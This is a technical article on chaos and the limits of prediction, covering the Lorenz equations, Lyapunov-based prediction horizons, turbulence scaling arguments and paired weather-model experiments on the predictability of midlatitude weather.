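# Chaos, prediction horizons and the limits of bottom-up simulation

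## What chaos is and how a prediction horizon is calculated

Chaos is irregular, never-repeating behaviour in a system whose rules contain no randomness. Weather is the usual example, but much smaller systems can also be chaotic, such as a ball bouncing between round posts. Two states that differ by too little to measure eventually become quite different, so a forecast from an imperfect measurement fails sooner or later. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré found this effect in the late 1880s in the motion of three bodies under gravity. *Chaos at Fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013) traces the modern field to a 1963 paper by Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT. Lorenz did not yet use the word "chaos", according to Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*; the mathematicians Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke introduced it in 1975.

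### Lorenz's three equations

Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, took a layer of fluid heated from below and cooled from above and stripped its description down to three numbers. X measures how strongly the fluid circulates, Y the temperature difference between the rising and the sinking current, and Z how far the temperature profile from bottom to top departs from a straight line. They change according to

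$$\frac{dX}{dt} = 10\,(Y - X), \qquad \frac{dY}{dt} = 28X - Y - XZ, \qquad \frac{dZ}{dt} = XY - \tfrac{8}{3}Z.$$

The 10 (written σ) is a property of the fluid, the 8/3 (written b) comes from the shape of the circulating cells, and the 28 (written r) measures how strongly heating drives the flow. Time is dimensionless.

The three numbers at one moment make up the state of the system. Each state corresponds to a point in three-dimensional space, and the succession of states forms a curve called the trajectory. The equations are deterministic. The present state fixes the rate of change of all three numbers, so exactly one trajectory runs through each point. Any number computed from the state, such as Z by itself or the square of X, is an observable.

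When r is below 1, the fluid stays still and only conducts heat. Above 1, it can settle into a steady circulation in either of two directions, until both circulations become unstable at about r = 24.74. Lorenz chose 28, a little past that point. He computed 6,000 steps of 0.01 time units each, at about a second per step. The resulting curve winds outward around one of the two steady states, crosses to the other, makes one or more turns there and crosses back. The number of turns follows no evident pattern.

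Friction and heat loss keep every trajectory inside a bounded region and shrink any volume of states. Lorenz calculated that a small volume shrinks to 0.00007 of its size in the time of one turn, about 0.7 time units. In the long run, only the attractor remains, a set with no volume. The University of Warwick course notes *Chaos in continuous-time dynamical systems* define an attractor by three properties: a trajectory that starts in the set stays in it, every trajectory that starts close enough approaches it, and no smaller set has both properties.

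A typical trajectory spends a fixed share of its time in each part of the attractor. The invariant measure gives those shares, which determine the long-run average of every observable. Two trajectories can have completely different values of Z at a given moment and still have the same average Z over a long enough period. Lorenz opened his paper with a similar observation, that the statistics of turbulent flow often behave regularly even though the details do not.

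### Sensitive dependence

Lorenz found the instability before he had the three equations. He was running a 12-variable weather model and, to examine one stretch of it more closely, restarted the run with numbers copied from an earlier printout. The computer stored six decimals, but the printout showed only three. In the case reported by APS, the American Physical Society, .506127 was printed as .506. After about two months of simulated weather, the second run looked nothing like the first. Lorenz suspected a weak vacuum tube until he compared the printouts. Motter and Campbell, drawing on his later description, recount that the difference began in the last decimal place and doubled roughly every four days. These figures are consistent with each other. An error of 0.000127 needs about twelve doublings to grow as large as 0.506, which at four days each takes 48 days. That falls in the second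 month, when Lorenz saw the resemblance disappear.

This is sensitive dependence, meaning that nearby states separate exponentially on average while the distance between them is small. In his 1963 paper, Lorenz gave a reason to expect instability in many systems besides his own models. A trajectory in a bounded region must eventually come back very close to a state it passed through before. If small differences stayed small, the trajectory would then stay close to its earlier path, and the behaviour would repeat, at least approximately. So a bounded system that never repeats, even approximately, must be unstable once its start-up transients have died away. The argument does not show how fast small differences grow. Lorenz was also careful about applying it to the atmosphere, because nobody has observed the atmosphere for long enough to be sure that it does not repeat.

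A simplification in the same paper shows how fast errors grow. Lorenz noticed that the height of each peak in Z almost exactly determines the height of the next, and he replaced this relation with an idealised rule for numbers between 0 and 1: double the number if it is below one half, and otherwise subtract the doubled number from 2. Under this rule, a small error ε doubles at each step, reaching 2ᵏε after k steps. Someone who knows the starting number to ten binary digits can follow the sequence for about ten steps, and each further digit extends this by about one step.

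Because computers round their numbers at every step, a computed chaotic trajectory is a poor guide to the exact trajectory from the same starting point. But Motter and Campbell point to a property called shadowing, which means that for a given stretch of time, an exact trajectory from a slightly different starting point stays close to the computed one. A computed run can therefore be a fair sample of how the system behaves even where it is useless as a forecast.

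### Deriving the horizon

Let δ₀ be the distance between the true starting state and a forecaster's estimate of it, and δ(t) the distance at a later time t. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, a review of the subject, start from the fact that a very small distance obeys linear equations. For almost every starting state its long-term growth is then exponential:

$$\delta(t) \approx \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t}, \qquad \lambda = \lim_{t\to\infty}\,\lim_{\delta_0\to 0}\,\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{\delta(t)}{\delta_0}.$$

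The number λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which very small errors grow. A positive λ indicates chaos. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.7.

Suppose the forecaster can live with an error of Δ. The forecast lasts until δ₀e^{λT} = Δ. Dividing by δ₀, taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

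T is the prediction horizon. The horizon can also be defined as the time until the forecast is no better than a random draw from the system's normal range. The formula is then only rough, because it assumes small errors and this Δ is large.

For Lorenz's equations, λ is about 0.906. *Structural Distinction in ODE and PDE Chaos* (2026) reports a recomputed value of 0.906 ± 0.001, with b rounded to 2.66. Warwick Tucker's computer-aided proof establishes that the attractor exists and that λ is positive, but the exact value of λ remains unknown, as *Strong Fast Invertibility and Lyapunov Exponents for Linear Systems* (2021) notes, so these figures are numerical estimates. *Lyapunov Exponents of Two Stochastic Lorenz 63 Systems* (2017) lists the system's other two exponents as 0 and −14.57. Because the negative exponent is so large, the flow flattens a small blob of states in one direction far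 more strongly than it stretches it in another, and the blob's volume shrinks even as errors grow.

If the starting error is 0.001 and the tolerance is 1, which is small compared with X's range of roughly −20 to 20, the prediction horizon is T = ln(1000)/0.906 ≈ 7.6 time units, or about eleven turns around the attractor. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely, to 0.000001, extends the horizon by only another 7.6 units, to 15.2, and a further thousandfold improvement adds the same amount again. Relaxing the tolerance from 1 to 10 adds about 2.5 units.

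Schötz and Boers (2025), in *Machine-Precision Prediction of Low-Dimensional Chaotic Systems from Noise-Free Data*, fitted high-degree polynomials to noise-free output of the Lorenz system, without using its equations. They counted a forecast as valid while its error stayed below half the system's standard deviation. Ordinary 64-bit numbers carry a relative error of about 2⁻⁵², so the formula gives a horizon of ln(0.5 × 2⁵²) ≈ 35 Lyapunov times. Their forecasts stayed valid for 36, while earlier machine-learning methods had reached at most 13. With data stored at 512 bits, they reached 105. They conclude that chaotic systems are in principle predictable arbitrarily far ahead, given enough data and sufficiently precise measurements and arithmetic. That seems right for a system of three equations, but each additional Lyapunov time requires a starting state 2.7 times more accurate, and no instrument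 measures a real fluid to sixteen digits.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) calculated the same kind of limit for pinball, on a page for the research group AI Impacts about what even an arbitrarily capable intelligence could predict. The board is flat and frictionless. Three disks of radius R = 2 cm stand in a triangle with gaps of L = 5 cm, and the ball bounces between them without losing speed.

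A ball whose path runs a distance b to the side of a disk's centre strikes the rim where the surface tilts by an angle θ, with b = R sin θ, and its direction turns by 2θ. Shift the incoming path sideways by a tiny db. The angle changes by dθ = db/(R cos θ), the outgoing directions differ by 2dθ, and across the gap to the next disk the two paths drift apart by at least 2L dθ. Since cos θ is never more than 1,

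$$db_1 \;\ge\; \frac{2L}{R}\,db_0 \;=\; 5\,db_0 .$$

After N bounces, the error has grown by a factor of at least 5ᴺ. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, grows 244-million-fold in twelve bounces, to 2.4 cm. That is more than a disk's radius, so one ball can hit the centre of a disk while another that started an atom's width away misses it. The horizon formula gives the same answer with bounces in place of time and ln 5 in place of λ. Heninger leaves out errors in the ball's velocity, which would shorten the horizon.

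Heninger sets the limit on precision at the width of an atom and justifies it loosely, by citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which a more exact position means a less exact velocity. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the principle alone would allow a precision nearer 10⁻¹⁷ metres. The atomic roughness of any real disk is a better reason to stop at an atom's width. Using the smaller figure would change little, because knowing the starting position ten million times more precisely extends the prediction by only ten bounces.

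### When the formula holds

The formula works only if the initial error and the tolerated error are both small compared with the system's normal range. In the Lorenz system, it would turn an error of 0.001 into one of about 74,000 after 20 time units, but the attractor is only some tens of units across, so real errors level off long before that. The exponent λ is also an average over the whole attractor, and errors can grow much more slowly or quickly at particular times. In Lorenz's own run, the trajectory circled one steady state from about step 85 to step 1650, with its swings growing only gradually, and a forecast within that stretch would have been far more accurate than λ suggests.

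The remaining condition is that one scale of motion dominates. The atmosphere has gusts a few metres across and storms a thousand kilometres across, and the rate at which the smallest errors grow may not apply to errors in a storm's position. Some systems with many scales may even have a horizon that better measurement cannot extend. In 1963 Lorenz wrote that the atmosphere's prediction horizon could be a few days or a few centuries, and he suggested estimating it by running pairs of simulations from nearly identical starting states.

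### Simulating from the bottom up

Bottom-up simulation means computing a system's large-scale behaviour from its finest relevant parts. Lorenz explained that fluid dynamics usually does not do this literally. The equations for all of a fluid's molecules are intractable, so physicists treat the fluid as continuous and then approximate it with values at a limited number of grid points. More computing power allows a finer grid but does not supply the starting values that grid needs, and in a chaotic system any error in those values will grow. The three-variable model is an extreme simplification. Lorenz warned that under strong convection its solutions would not resemble those of the full fluid equations, so the figure of 7.6 time units applies to his three equations and not to any real fluid.

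Lorenz later distinguished two kinds of prediction. Prediction of the first kind is forecasting from a known starting state. Prediction of the second kind is forecasting how a system's statistics respond to a change in external conditions, such as stronger heating, which raises r. The logarithmic formula applies only to the first kind.

How long does detailed prediction last in weather and other real systems, and how much can finer measurement and more computing extend it? Which averages, responses and bounds stay predictable once the details are lost, and could engineers limit their claims that an AI system is safe to such quantities? The evidence on these questions varies in strength. Scaling theory can suggest that a limit exists and roughly where it lies, if its assumptions about the flow are right. Simulation experiments measure error growth directly, but only in a model. Forecast records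 cover the real atmosphere, but it is hard to separate the atmosphere's own limits from the failings of instruments and models. A mathematical proof is certain for the equations it covers, but forecasters seldom use those equations. Work on responsibility and safety relies largely on conceptual argument, which can establish what follows from a premise but cannot test whether the premise is true.

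## Scaling theory and why finer measurement may stop helping

In Lorenz's three-equation system, better measurement can extend a forecast without limit, however slowly. In a turbulent fluid, there may be a limit. The fluid contains swirling motions of every size from the largest down to a millimetre or less, and the small ones change much faster than the large ones. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, argued that each improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before, and that the total gain is finite. Two nearly identical states would become as different as two randomly chosen ones within a time that "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

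Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) reviewed the historical record in *The real butterfly effect* and concluded that Lorenz meant this stronger claim, which they called the real butterfly effect. Most people now use "butterfly effect" to mean ordinary sensitive dependence.

### The series of turnover times

An eddy's turnover time is roughly its size ℓ divided by its velocity u. In three-dimensional turbulence, energy enters at the largest eddies and passes to smaller and smaller ones until viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, turns it into heat. Let ε be the rate at which each kilogram of fluid passes energy down. Andrei Kolmogorov's 1941 theory of turbulence assumes that the velocity of a mid-sized eddy depends only on ε and ℓ. Since ε has units of m²/s³, the only combination with the units of a velocity is (εℓ)^(1/3), up to a constant. This gives

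$$\tau(\ell) = \frac{\ell}{u} = \varepsilon^{-1/3}\,\ell^{2/3} = T_0\left(\frac{\ell}{L}\right)^{2/3},$$

where L and T₀ are the size and the turnover time of the largest eddies. An eddy of half the size turns over in 2^(−2/3), or 63%, of the time.

Now suppose a forecaster knows every eddy perfectly except the very smallest. Those push on the eddies twice their size, and after about one turnover of the larger eddies, the forecaster has lost track of them too. The error then moves up to the next size, and so on. Adding the times, starting with the largest eddies, gives

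$$T \approx T_0\,(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + \dots) = \frac{T_0}{1-2^{-2/3}} \approx 2.7\,T_0 .$$

If the forecaster knows only the eddies down to an eighth of the largest size, the horizon is the sum of the first four terms, about 2.3 T₀. Knowing all the smaller eddies perfectly would add only about 0.4 T₀.

The 2.7 is approximate, because an error might need half a turnover or two turnovers to move up one step, but the total is finite either way. As a rough check, a storm system 1,000 km across with winds of 10 m/s turns over in about 28 hours, so detailed forecasts of it should fail after a little over three days. Lorenz found about the same limit with a more careful calculation.

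### Lorenz's model and the two-week figure

Lorenz did not simply assume that errors climb one step per turnover. As Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, explain, he started from an equation for flow in a flat, two-dimensional layer and derived from it how errors at each scale feed errors at the others. He grouped the scales into octaves, each covering a factor of two in size. If Z lists the average error energy in each octave, the result is

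$$\frac{d^2 Z}{dt^2} = C\,Z ,$$

where the matrix C depends on how much energy the flow itself has at each scale. Lorenz put in that distribution by hand. Whenever the error in one octave reached its maximum, he froze it there as a constant source of error for the remaining octaves and carried on. The gaps between successive saturation times shrank by a factor of about 2^(−2/3) per octave, the same ratio as in the turnover series. With the constants he chose, forecasts lasted about an hour for motions the size of a cumulus cloud, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest scales. Leung and colleagues put his estimate of the overall limit at slightly over two weeks.

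Bo-Wen Shen and co-authors object to deriving a two-week limit from this model. They trace the figure to an earlier estimate, which Charney and colleagues documented in 1966. It relied on an error-doubling time of five days in the Mintz-Arakawa model, an early computer simulation of the atmosphere. At that rate an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks. A doubling time by itself doesn't limit how far ahead we can forecast, because each halving of the initial error adds another five days. Shen and co-authors also argue that the 1969 model cannot establish the atmosphere's intrinsic predictability, because it leaves out some atmospheric processes and depends on an assumption about how errors saturate. Intrinsic predictability is how far ahead a nearly perfect model could forecast from a nearly perfect starting state, whereas practical predictability is the range that today's models and measurements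 allow. The objection seems right about the two-week figure, but it weakens the claim that some finite limit exists much less, because that claim depends only on how quickly turnover times shrink with size.

### Why the energy spectrum decides the matter

Turnover times do not shrink equally fast in every flow. The energy spectrum E(k) gives the flow's kinetic energy at each wavenumber k, which is roughly one divided by the eddy size. On logarithmic axes the spectrum is often close to a straight line, and its slope measures how quickly energy falls off towards small eddies. Kolmogorov's theory corresponds to a slope of −5/3. For a general slope of −p, the only time that E(k) and k can form is

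$$\tau(k) \sim \left[k^3E(k)\right]^{-1/2} \sim k^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{3-p}{2}.$$

Each octave therefore takes 2^(−β) times as long as the next larger one. A slope of −5/3 gives β = 2/3 and a total of 2.7 T₀, while a slope of −7/3 gives β = 1/3 and a total of 4.8 T₀. At −3, β is zero and every octave takes equally long. Each halving of the smallest measured eddy size then adds the same amount of time, much as in the logarithmic horizon formula, so the total can grow without limit. Lorenz's calculations gave β = 2/3 and 1/3 for the first two slopes, and he guessed the third value by extending the line.

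This exposed a weakness in Lorenz's model. It uses an equation for two-dimensional flow, which has a spectral slope close to −3 when stirred at large scales, yet Lorenz emphasised the results for a slope of −5/3. Rotunno and Snyder (2008) addressed this objection in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows with many scales of motion*. They found that predictability is limited with a −5/3 slope and unlimited with a −3 slope. According to Leung and colleagues, they also showed that the slope matters much more than the choice of equation. Lorenz's conclusion therefore still holds for any flow that has the −5/3 slope.

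The borderline case is unsettled. Leung and colleagues solved Lorenz's model for a slope of −3 and found β = 0.05 instead of zero. They then simulated the full two-dimensional equation directly, using five pairs of runs that differed only in a small-scale disturbance, and found β = 0.24. Both values give the series a finite sum, about 29 times the duration of the largest-scale step for the first and 6.5 times for the second. Leung and colleagues could not explain the disagreement with Lorenz. The simulations covered only a few octaves, so they are weak evidence about ever smaller scales.

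There is also an apparent contradiction with a mathematical proof. Olga Ladyzhenskaya showed that the two-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations for a viscous fluid, have exactly one solution for each starting state, and that this solution depends continuously on the starting state. If w is the difference between two solutions, then up to any chosen time T,

$$\lVert w(t)\rVert \le K(T)\,\lVert w(0)\rVert .$$

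A forecaster can therefore make the error at time T as small as desired by starting with a small enough error, whatever the slope of the spectrum. Leung and colleagues reconciled this with Lorenz by showing that K grows exponentially with the integral of k²E(k), which measures how sharply the velocity varies from place to place. When the slope is shallower than −3, this integral keeps rising as a model includes smaller eddies. The initial error would have to shrink exponentially to compensate, but confining it to smaller eddies shrinks it only as a power of their size. Viscosity eventually stops the integral from growing, but weather models would have to resolve eddies at least seven or eight orders of magnitude smaller than they do now to benefit. The two-dimensional equations therefore have a finite prediction horizon in practice, even though they are predictable indefinitely in principle.

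The real atmosphere has a slope near −3 at the scale of large weather systems and near −5/3 at smaller scales. The argument depends on the slope just above the scales where viscosity takes over, so the finite horizon should apply. However, Leung found in a doctoral thesis that, in simplified turbulence models with both slopes, the −3 range strongly damps the fast error growth in the neighbouring part of the −5/3 range. The fast growth might therefore appear only once global models resolve scales of a few kilometres. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) is more optimistic, with calculations for two-dimensional flow without viscosity in which interactions among many scales made the large-scale motion more predictable. Those calculations are most relevant to the largest scales, where the atmosphere most resembles a flat layer.

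Small eddies may not be the main problem for today's forecasts. Under Kolmogorov scaling, velocity grows with the cube root of size, so 10-kilometre eddies move ten times as fast as 10-metre ones. A 10% error in the velocity of the larger eddies is therefore as big as complete ignorance of the smaller ones. Durran and Gingrich (2014) compared a modified version of Lorenz's model with ensemble simulations (sets of runs started from slightly different states) of two winter storms. The initial errors were largest at the longest wavelengths, which suggested to them that large-scale errors may often limit such forecasts. If so, better measurement of the large scales can still improve forecasts well before they reach the limit implied by the series argument.

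### A growth rate that depends on the size of the error

At first sight, the turnover series conflicts with the horizon formula based on the Lyapunov exponent λ. In turbulence, very small errors grow at the pace of the fastest eddies, so λ is roughly one divided by the smallest turnover time. That time depends on the Reynolds number, Re = UL/ν, where U is the velocity of the largest eddies and ν the viscosity. The estimate, due to David Ruelle, is

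$$\lambda \approx \frac{1}{T_0}\sqrt{Re}.$$

In *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (2024), Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues give typical values of U = 3.42 m/s, L = 1 km and Re ≈ 2.3 × 10⁸ for the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere. At these values, the largest eddies turn over in about five minutes and the smallest, half a millimetre across, in about 0.02 seconds. If λ governed the whole forecast, extending it by one second would require an initial error more than 10²² times smaller. The formula also implies that the horizon shrinks towards zero as the Reynolds number rises, whereas the series gives a horizon of 2.7 large-eddy turnovers at any Reynolds number.

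In *Predictability in Systems with Many Characteristic Times*, Aurell, Boffetta and colleagues explained the conflict with a chain of ten simple chaotic rules. Each rule stood for eddies of one size, had its own growth rate, and was weakly coupled to its neighbour. They introduced an error of 10⁻⁸ in the fastest variable only and tracked the error in the slowest. It first grew at the fastest variable's rate. Once the fastest variable's error saturated, growth slowed to the next variable's rate, and so on along the chain. The overall curve looked like a power of time but consisted of successive exponentials. The largest Lyapunov exponent described only the first stretch and had almost no effect on when the slowest variable became unpredictable.

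A quantity called the finite-size Lyapunov exponent captures this behaviour by assigning a growth rate to each size of error. To measure it, a researcher runs two simulations from slightly different states, waits until their difference reaches δ, and records how long it takes to grow from δ to rδ, where r is a modest factor such as 2. Averaging this time τ(δ) over many repetitions gives

$$\lambda(\delta) = \frac{\ln r}{\langle\tau(\delta)\rangle}, \qquad T \sim \int_{\delta_0}^{\Delta}\frac{d\delta}{\delta\,\lambda(\delta)} ,$$

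where T is again the horizon for an initial error δ₀ and a tolerance Δ. For very small δ, λ(δ) equals the ordinary exponent λ, and the integral reproduces the logarithmic formula.

Larger errors behave differently. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, derive the rate from Kolmogorov's theory. An error in velocity of size δ grows at the pace of eddies whose own velocity is δ, which makes λ(δ) ≈ ε/δ². Up to a constant factor, the horizon becomes

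$$T \sim \frac{\Delta^2-\delta_0^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

As the initial error δ₀ goes to zero, the forecast time T approaches a finite limit, Δ²/ε, where Δ is the tolerance. Reducing the initial error from a tenth of the tolerance to a hundredth lengthens the forecast by 1%, whereas it would double the forecast time if errors grew purely exponentially.

Valadão and colleagues tested both regimes in a shell model, a drastically simplified version of turbulence that keeps one complex number for each octave of scales and lets only nearby octaves interact. They compared two viscosities a hundredfold apart. The growth rate of small errors depended on the viscosity, but once the error δ exceeded the velocity of the smallest eddies, the growth rate was the same at both viscosities and fell as 1/δ². They note that earlier simulations of three-dimensional turbulence showed the same pattern, so this part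 of the theory has support beyond shell models.

For the lowest kilometre of air, the crossover between the regimes is at about 3 cm/s. Smaller initial errors fall in the exponential regime, where better measurement in principle keeps helping. But the random motion of air molecules keeps disturbing the flow, even if the starting state is perfect. At the scale of the smallest eddies, this thermal noise has a velocity of about 0.005 mm/s. With Ruelle's estimate of λ, noise of that size grows to 3 cm/s in about 0.2 seconds, so measuring the air down to the limit set by its molecules would add only that much to the forecast.

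Thermal noise could also mask the disturbance from an actual butterfly. Valadão and colleagues disturbed their shell model at a scale where viscosity dominates. The disturbance shrank for about 8.5 turnovers of the smallest eddies before it began to grow. In equations without noise, it always grew eventually. In a real fluid, it could shrink until it was indistinguishable from the random motion of the molecules, which would disturb the large scales with or without the butterfly.

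### Randomness that remains when the noise vanishes

An equation can be deterministic in form and still fail to fix the future. Take two particles drifting apart in a turbulent flow. Without viscosity, their relative velocity grows with the cube root of their distance r. In suitable units,

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = r^{1/3}, \qquad r(0)=0 .$$

One exact solution is r = 0 for all time, in which the particles stay together. Another is r = (2t/3)^(3/2), in which they separate at once. The usual guarantee of a single solution fails because r^(1/3) rises infinitely steeply at zero.

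A little viscosity smooths the flow at the smallest distances, which makes each particle's path unique again, and a little noise pushes the particles apart at random. As both go to zero, the particles stay together if the noise vanishes first, but if the viscosity vanishes first, they separate by a random distance whose probability distribution keeps a definite width however weak the noise becomes. Physicists call this random separation spontaneous stochasticity. Mathematicians have proved that it occurs for particles in the Kraichnan model, an idealised random flow. The real butterfly effect would be the same phenomenon in the velocity of the fluid itself.

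Bandak and colleagues looked for it in a shell model with thermal noise, using the atmospheric values above. Directly simulating the fluid equations with thermal noise was out of reach, since the best such simulations had managed a Reynolds number of about 500. They started many runs from exactly the same state and gave each its own random noise. The differences appeared first at the smallest scales and then travelled upwards as a wave, much as in Lorenz's calculation. At scales above about 10 cm, the runs lost their resemblance after

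$$t_r = 3.4\,\varepsilon^{-1/3}\,\ell^{2/3},$$

or 3.4 turnovers of eddies of size ℓ, not far from the 2.7 of the simple series. For eddies 100 m across, that is about three and a half minutes. At the scale they examined most closely, the spread between runs was four to five orders of magnitude larger than anything thermal noise could cause directly.

As Bandak and colleagues raised the Reynolds number, the probability distribution of the velocity at a given scale and time settled on a fixed shape, which was the same for two types of noise. Individual flows became unpredictable after a few turnovers, but the probabilities of their outcomes could still be predicted. This holds only if the noise does not vanish too quickly as the Reynolds number rises. The researchers estimate the threshold at about exp(−√Re). For the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere, that is a number with more than 6,000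 zeros after the decimal point, and thermal noise is far above it.

A shell model has no geometry, so it leaves open whether the vortices and sheets of a real flow would change the outcome. In *Spontaneous stochasticity in the fluctuating Navier-Stokes equations on a logarithmic lattice*, Ortiz, Campolina and Mailybaev (2025) came closer to a real flow by keeping the form of the three-dimensional equations. They retained only wavenumbers that increase by a constant factor, which removes most of the computation. One experiment started from a smooth flow whose rotation rate, without viscosity, became infinite at a time of about 0.11 in their units. Before then, at time 0.075, raising the Reynolds number from 10³ to 10⁵ narrowed the distribution of outcomes towards a single value. Afterwards, at time 0.2, the distribution kept a finite width and converged to a fixed shape, even with a noise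 amplitude of 10⁻¹³. They reported results at the wavenumbers where convergence was quickest. They expect the others to converge at higher Reynolds numbers but have not yet shown this.

Valadão and colleagues conclude that at high Reynolds numbers nature itself is "fundamentally and spontaneously stochastic". That is too strong, because shell models and logarithmic lattices are reduced models, and nobody has proved that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations have a finite horizon of this kind or become spontaneously stochastic. Ortiz and colleagues write that nobody had tested spontaneous stochasticity numerically in those equations. The closest work they cite is a two-dimensional simulation of an unstable boundary between two streams. Proving that the three-dimensional equations always have unique, well-behaved solutions would not settle the practical question, because the two-dimensional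 equations already have such solutions and a forecaster who cannot resolve the viscous scales still faces a finite horizon.

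## Paired simulations of weather, planets and plankton

Since the 1960s, meteorologists have measured error growth directly in weather models, which include the rain, jet streams and planetary rotation that shell models leave out. They start one model from two nearly identical states and time how long the runs stay similar. Both runs obey the same equations, so any difference between them comes from the starting states. Predictability is lost once the runs differ as much as two states picked at random from the model's normal weather.

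This measures the model's horizon. The atmosphere has the same horizon only if errors grow in the model as they do in real air. Comparing paired runs cannot test this, because both runs share any mistake in the equations.

### Estimates from the 1960s to 1982

The 1966 report behind the two-week figure, by a panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney, drew on three global models in which errors grew at very different rates. *Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere* (2023) recounts that errors doubled in five days in the Mintz-Arakawa model, doubled in ten days in another, and did not grow in the third. Warren Washington, who helped with the first error-growth run of the Mintz-Arakawa model, recalls in UCAR's *Early history of global atmospheric and climate modeling at NCAR* that the group used a medical school's computer, which was idle at weekends.

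The panel relied on the Mintz-Arakawa result, although its own runs had stayed predictable for longer than two weeks. According to *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, the runs lost all predictability in the Northern Hemisphere after 19 to 29 days, depending on the shape of the initial disturbance. The paper also explains why errors grew slowly in the ten-day model. Its simulated weather was almost periodic for the first month, and this unrealistic regularity made the atmosphere look too predictable. When the weather became more irregular, errors doubled in six or seven days.

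Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, took paired runs from existing forecasts. Every day, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) issued forecasts for one to ten days ahead. Each day's forecasts started from an analysis, the best estimate of the present state, which combines observations with a short forecast. Friday's analysis and Thursday's one-day forecast for Friday are two slightly different versions of Friday's weather. The model had already run forward from both, so Lorenz could compare their predictions for Saturday, Sunday and so on.

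He did this for 100 days in the winter of 1980–81, using the height of the surface where air pressure is 500 millibars, roughly halfway up through the mass of the atmosphere. A typical difference of 25 metres took about 3.5 days to double. Larger differences grew more slowly and levelled off near 110 metres. Lorenz described this with

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = aE - bE^2 ,$$

where E is the error, a the growth rate of very small errors and b the strength of the levelling off. The best fit gave a doubling time of 2.4 days for very small errors.

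Errors in the real forecasts grew about twice as fast as the differences between the paired runs. Lorenz took this gap as a measure of how much a better model could improve forecasts, and he expected that ten-day forecasts could become as good as the seven-day forecasts of 1982. The range of useful forecasts has since grown by about that much, from seven days in the late 1980s to about ten. But Lorenz also noted that estimated doubling times for errors had tended to shrink as models became more realistic. If that continued, further improvements to models would also shorten the estimated limit of useful forecasts.

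### Ten days now and perhaps fifteen later

In *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with far more detailed models. They used ECMWF's forecasting model, with grid points about 9 km apart, and started it on six dates, 24–26 December 2015 and 24–26 June 2016. For each date they ran two ensembles of ten 20-day simulations. In one ensemble, the starting conditions differed by as much as ECMWF's own alternative analyses of the day's weather, which represents today's uncertainty. In the other, they cut those differences to a tenth, a precision they thought future observations would probably never reach.

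With today's starting errors, the ensemble members became as different from one another as randomly chosen weather states after 10 to 12 days. With a tenth of the error, this took 14 to 15 days. Zhang and colleagues also compared the forecasts with the observed weather. A forecast is usually considered useful if the correlation between predicted and observed departures from normal is at least 60%. Correlations fell to that level after about 10 days with today's errors and 13 to 15 days with the smaller errors. Results were similar for the Southern Hemisphere.

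One of the December forecasts illustrates this loss of predictability. A cold spell hit northern Europe in early January 2016, but the unperturbed forecast from 24 December missed it. A run whose starting state differed from that forecast's by a tenth of today's uncertainty predicted slightly mild weather in northern Europe and extreme cold across most of the United States. The American cold did not occur.

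Small features became unpredictable much sooner. Winds at scales below 200 km lost all predictability in less than three days, those below 400 km in less than five and those below 1,000 km in less than ten. The turnover series gave a limit of only about three days for a 1,000-km storm, and the steeper energy spectrum of large weather systems may explain much of the difference.

Zhang and colleagues had the computing resources for only one pair of runs at 3 km. They used an American model that computes thunderstorms directly instead of estimating their combined effect, and each run covered ten days from 24 December 2015. The two runs took three to five days to become as different as today's analyses are from each other, in line with the 9 km model. The sample is larger than a single pair suggests, because each hemisphere contains five to ten large weather systems at any moment, but all of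 them came from the same ten days.

To see what even smaller starting errors would achieve, the researchers fitted a variant of Lorenz's equation,

$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt} = (\alpha\varepsilon + \beta)(1-\varepsilon),$$

where ε is the error variance as a share of its maximum and α is the growth rate of large-scale errors. The added constant β stands for error that keeps arriving from small scales even when the starting state is perfect. Integrating from a starting error ε₀ to a tolerance Δ gives the horizon

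$$T = \frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}\,\ln\frac{(\alpha\Delta+\beta)(1-\varepsilon_0)}{(\alpha\varepsilon_0+\beta)(1-\Delta)} .$$

As ε₀ shrinks, T grows without limit if β is zero but approaches a ceiling if β is positive. Once ε₀ is well below β/α, more precise measurement barely increases T. When Zhang and colleagues set the starting error to 10⁻¹⁰, the curve nearly coincided with the one for a tenth of today's error.

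They concluded that reducing the error in the starting state tenfold could extend forecasts by up to five days. They estimated that cutting today's error by 20% would add about a day and halving it would add about two. That leaves at most three days for the remaining fivefold reduction, so later halvings would add less time on average than the first.

### The objection of Žagar and Szunyogh

Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh published a comment questioning the starting errors and the neglect of model errors. Operational ensembles also include disturbances chosen for their fast growth and random adjustments that represent model errors. Zhang's group left these out, so its ensembles might not spread as real forecast errors do. Analysis errors are also largest in the tropics and at large scales. Dividing all the starting errors by ten therefore removes more error there than elsewhere, which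 might explain much of the improvement in midlatitude forecast range.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"*, compared their June runs with ECMWF's full operational ensemble for the same period. The operational ensemble's spread grew faster than theirs for the first two days, then at nearly the same rate. Ten of the operational members gave almost the same result as all fifty. The omitted disturbances therefore seem to matter little for a horizon of ten days or more.

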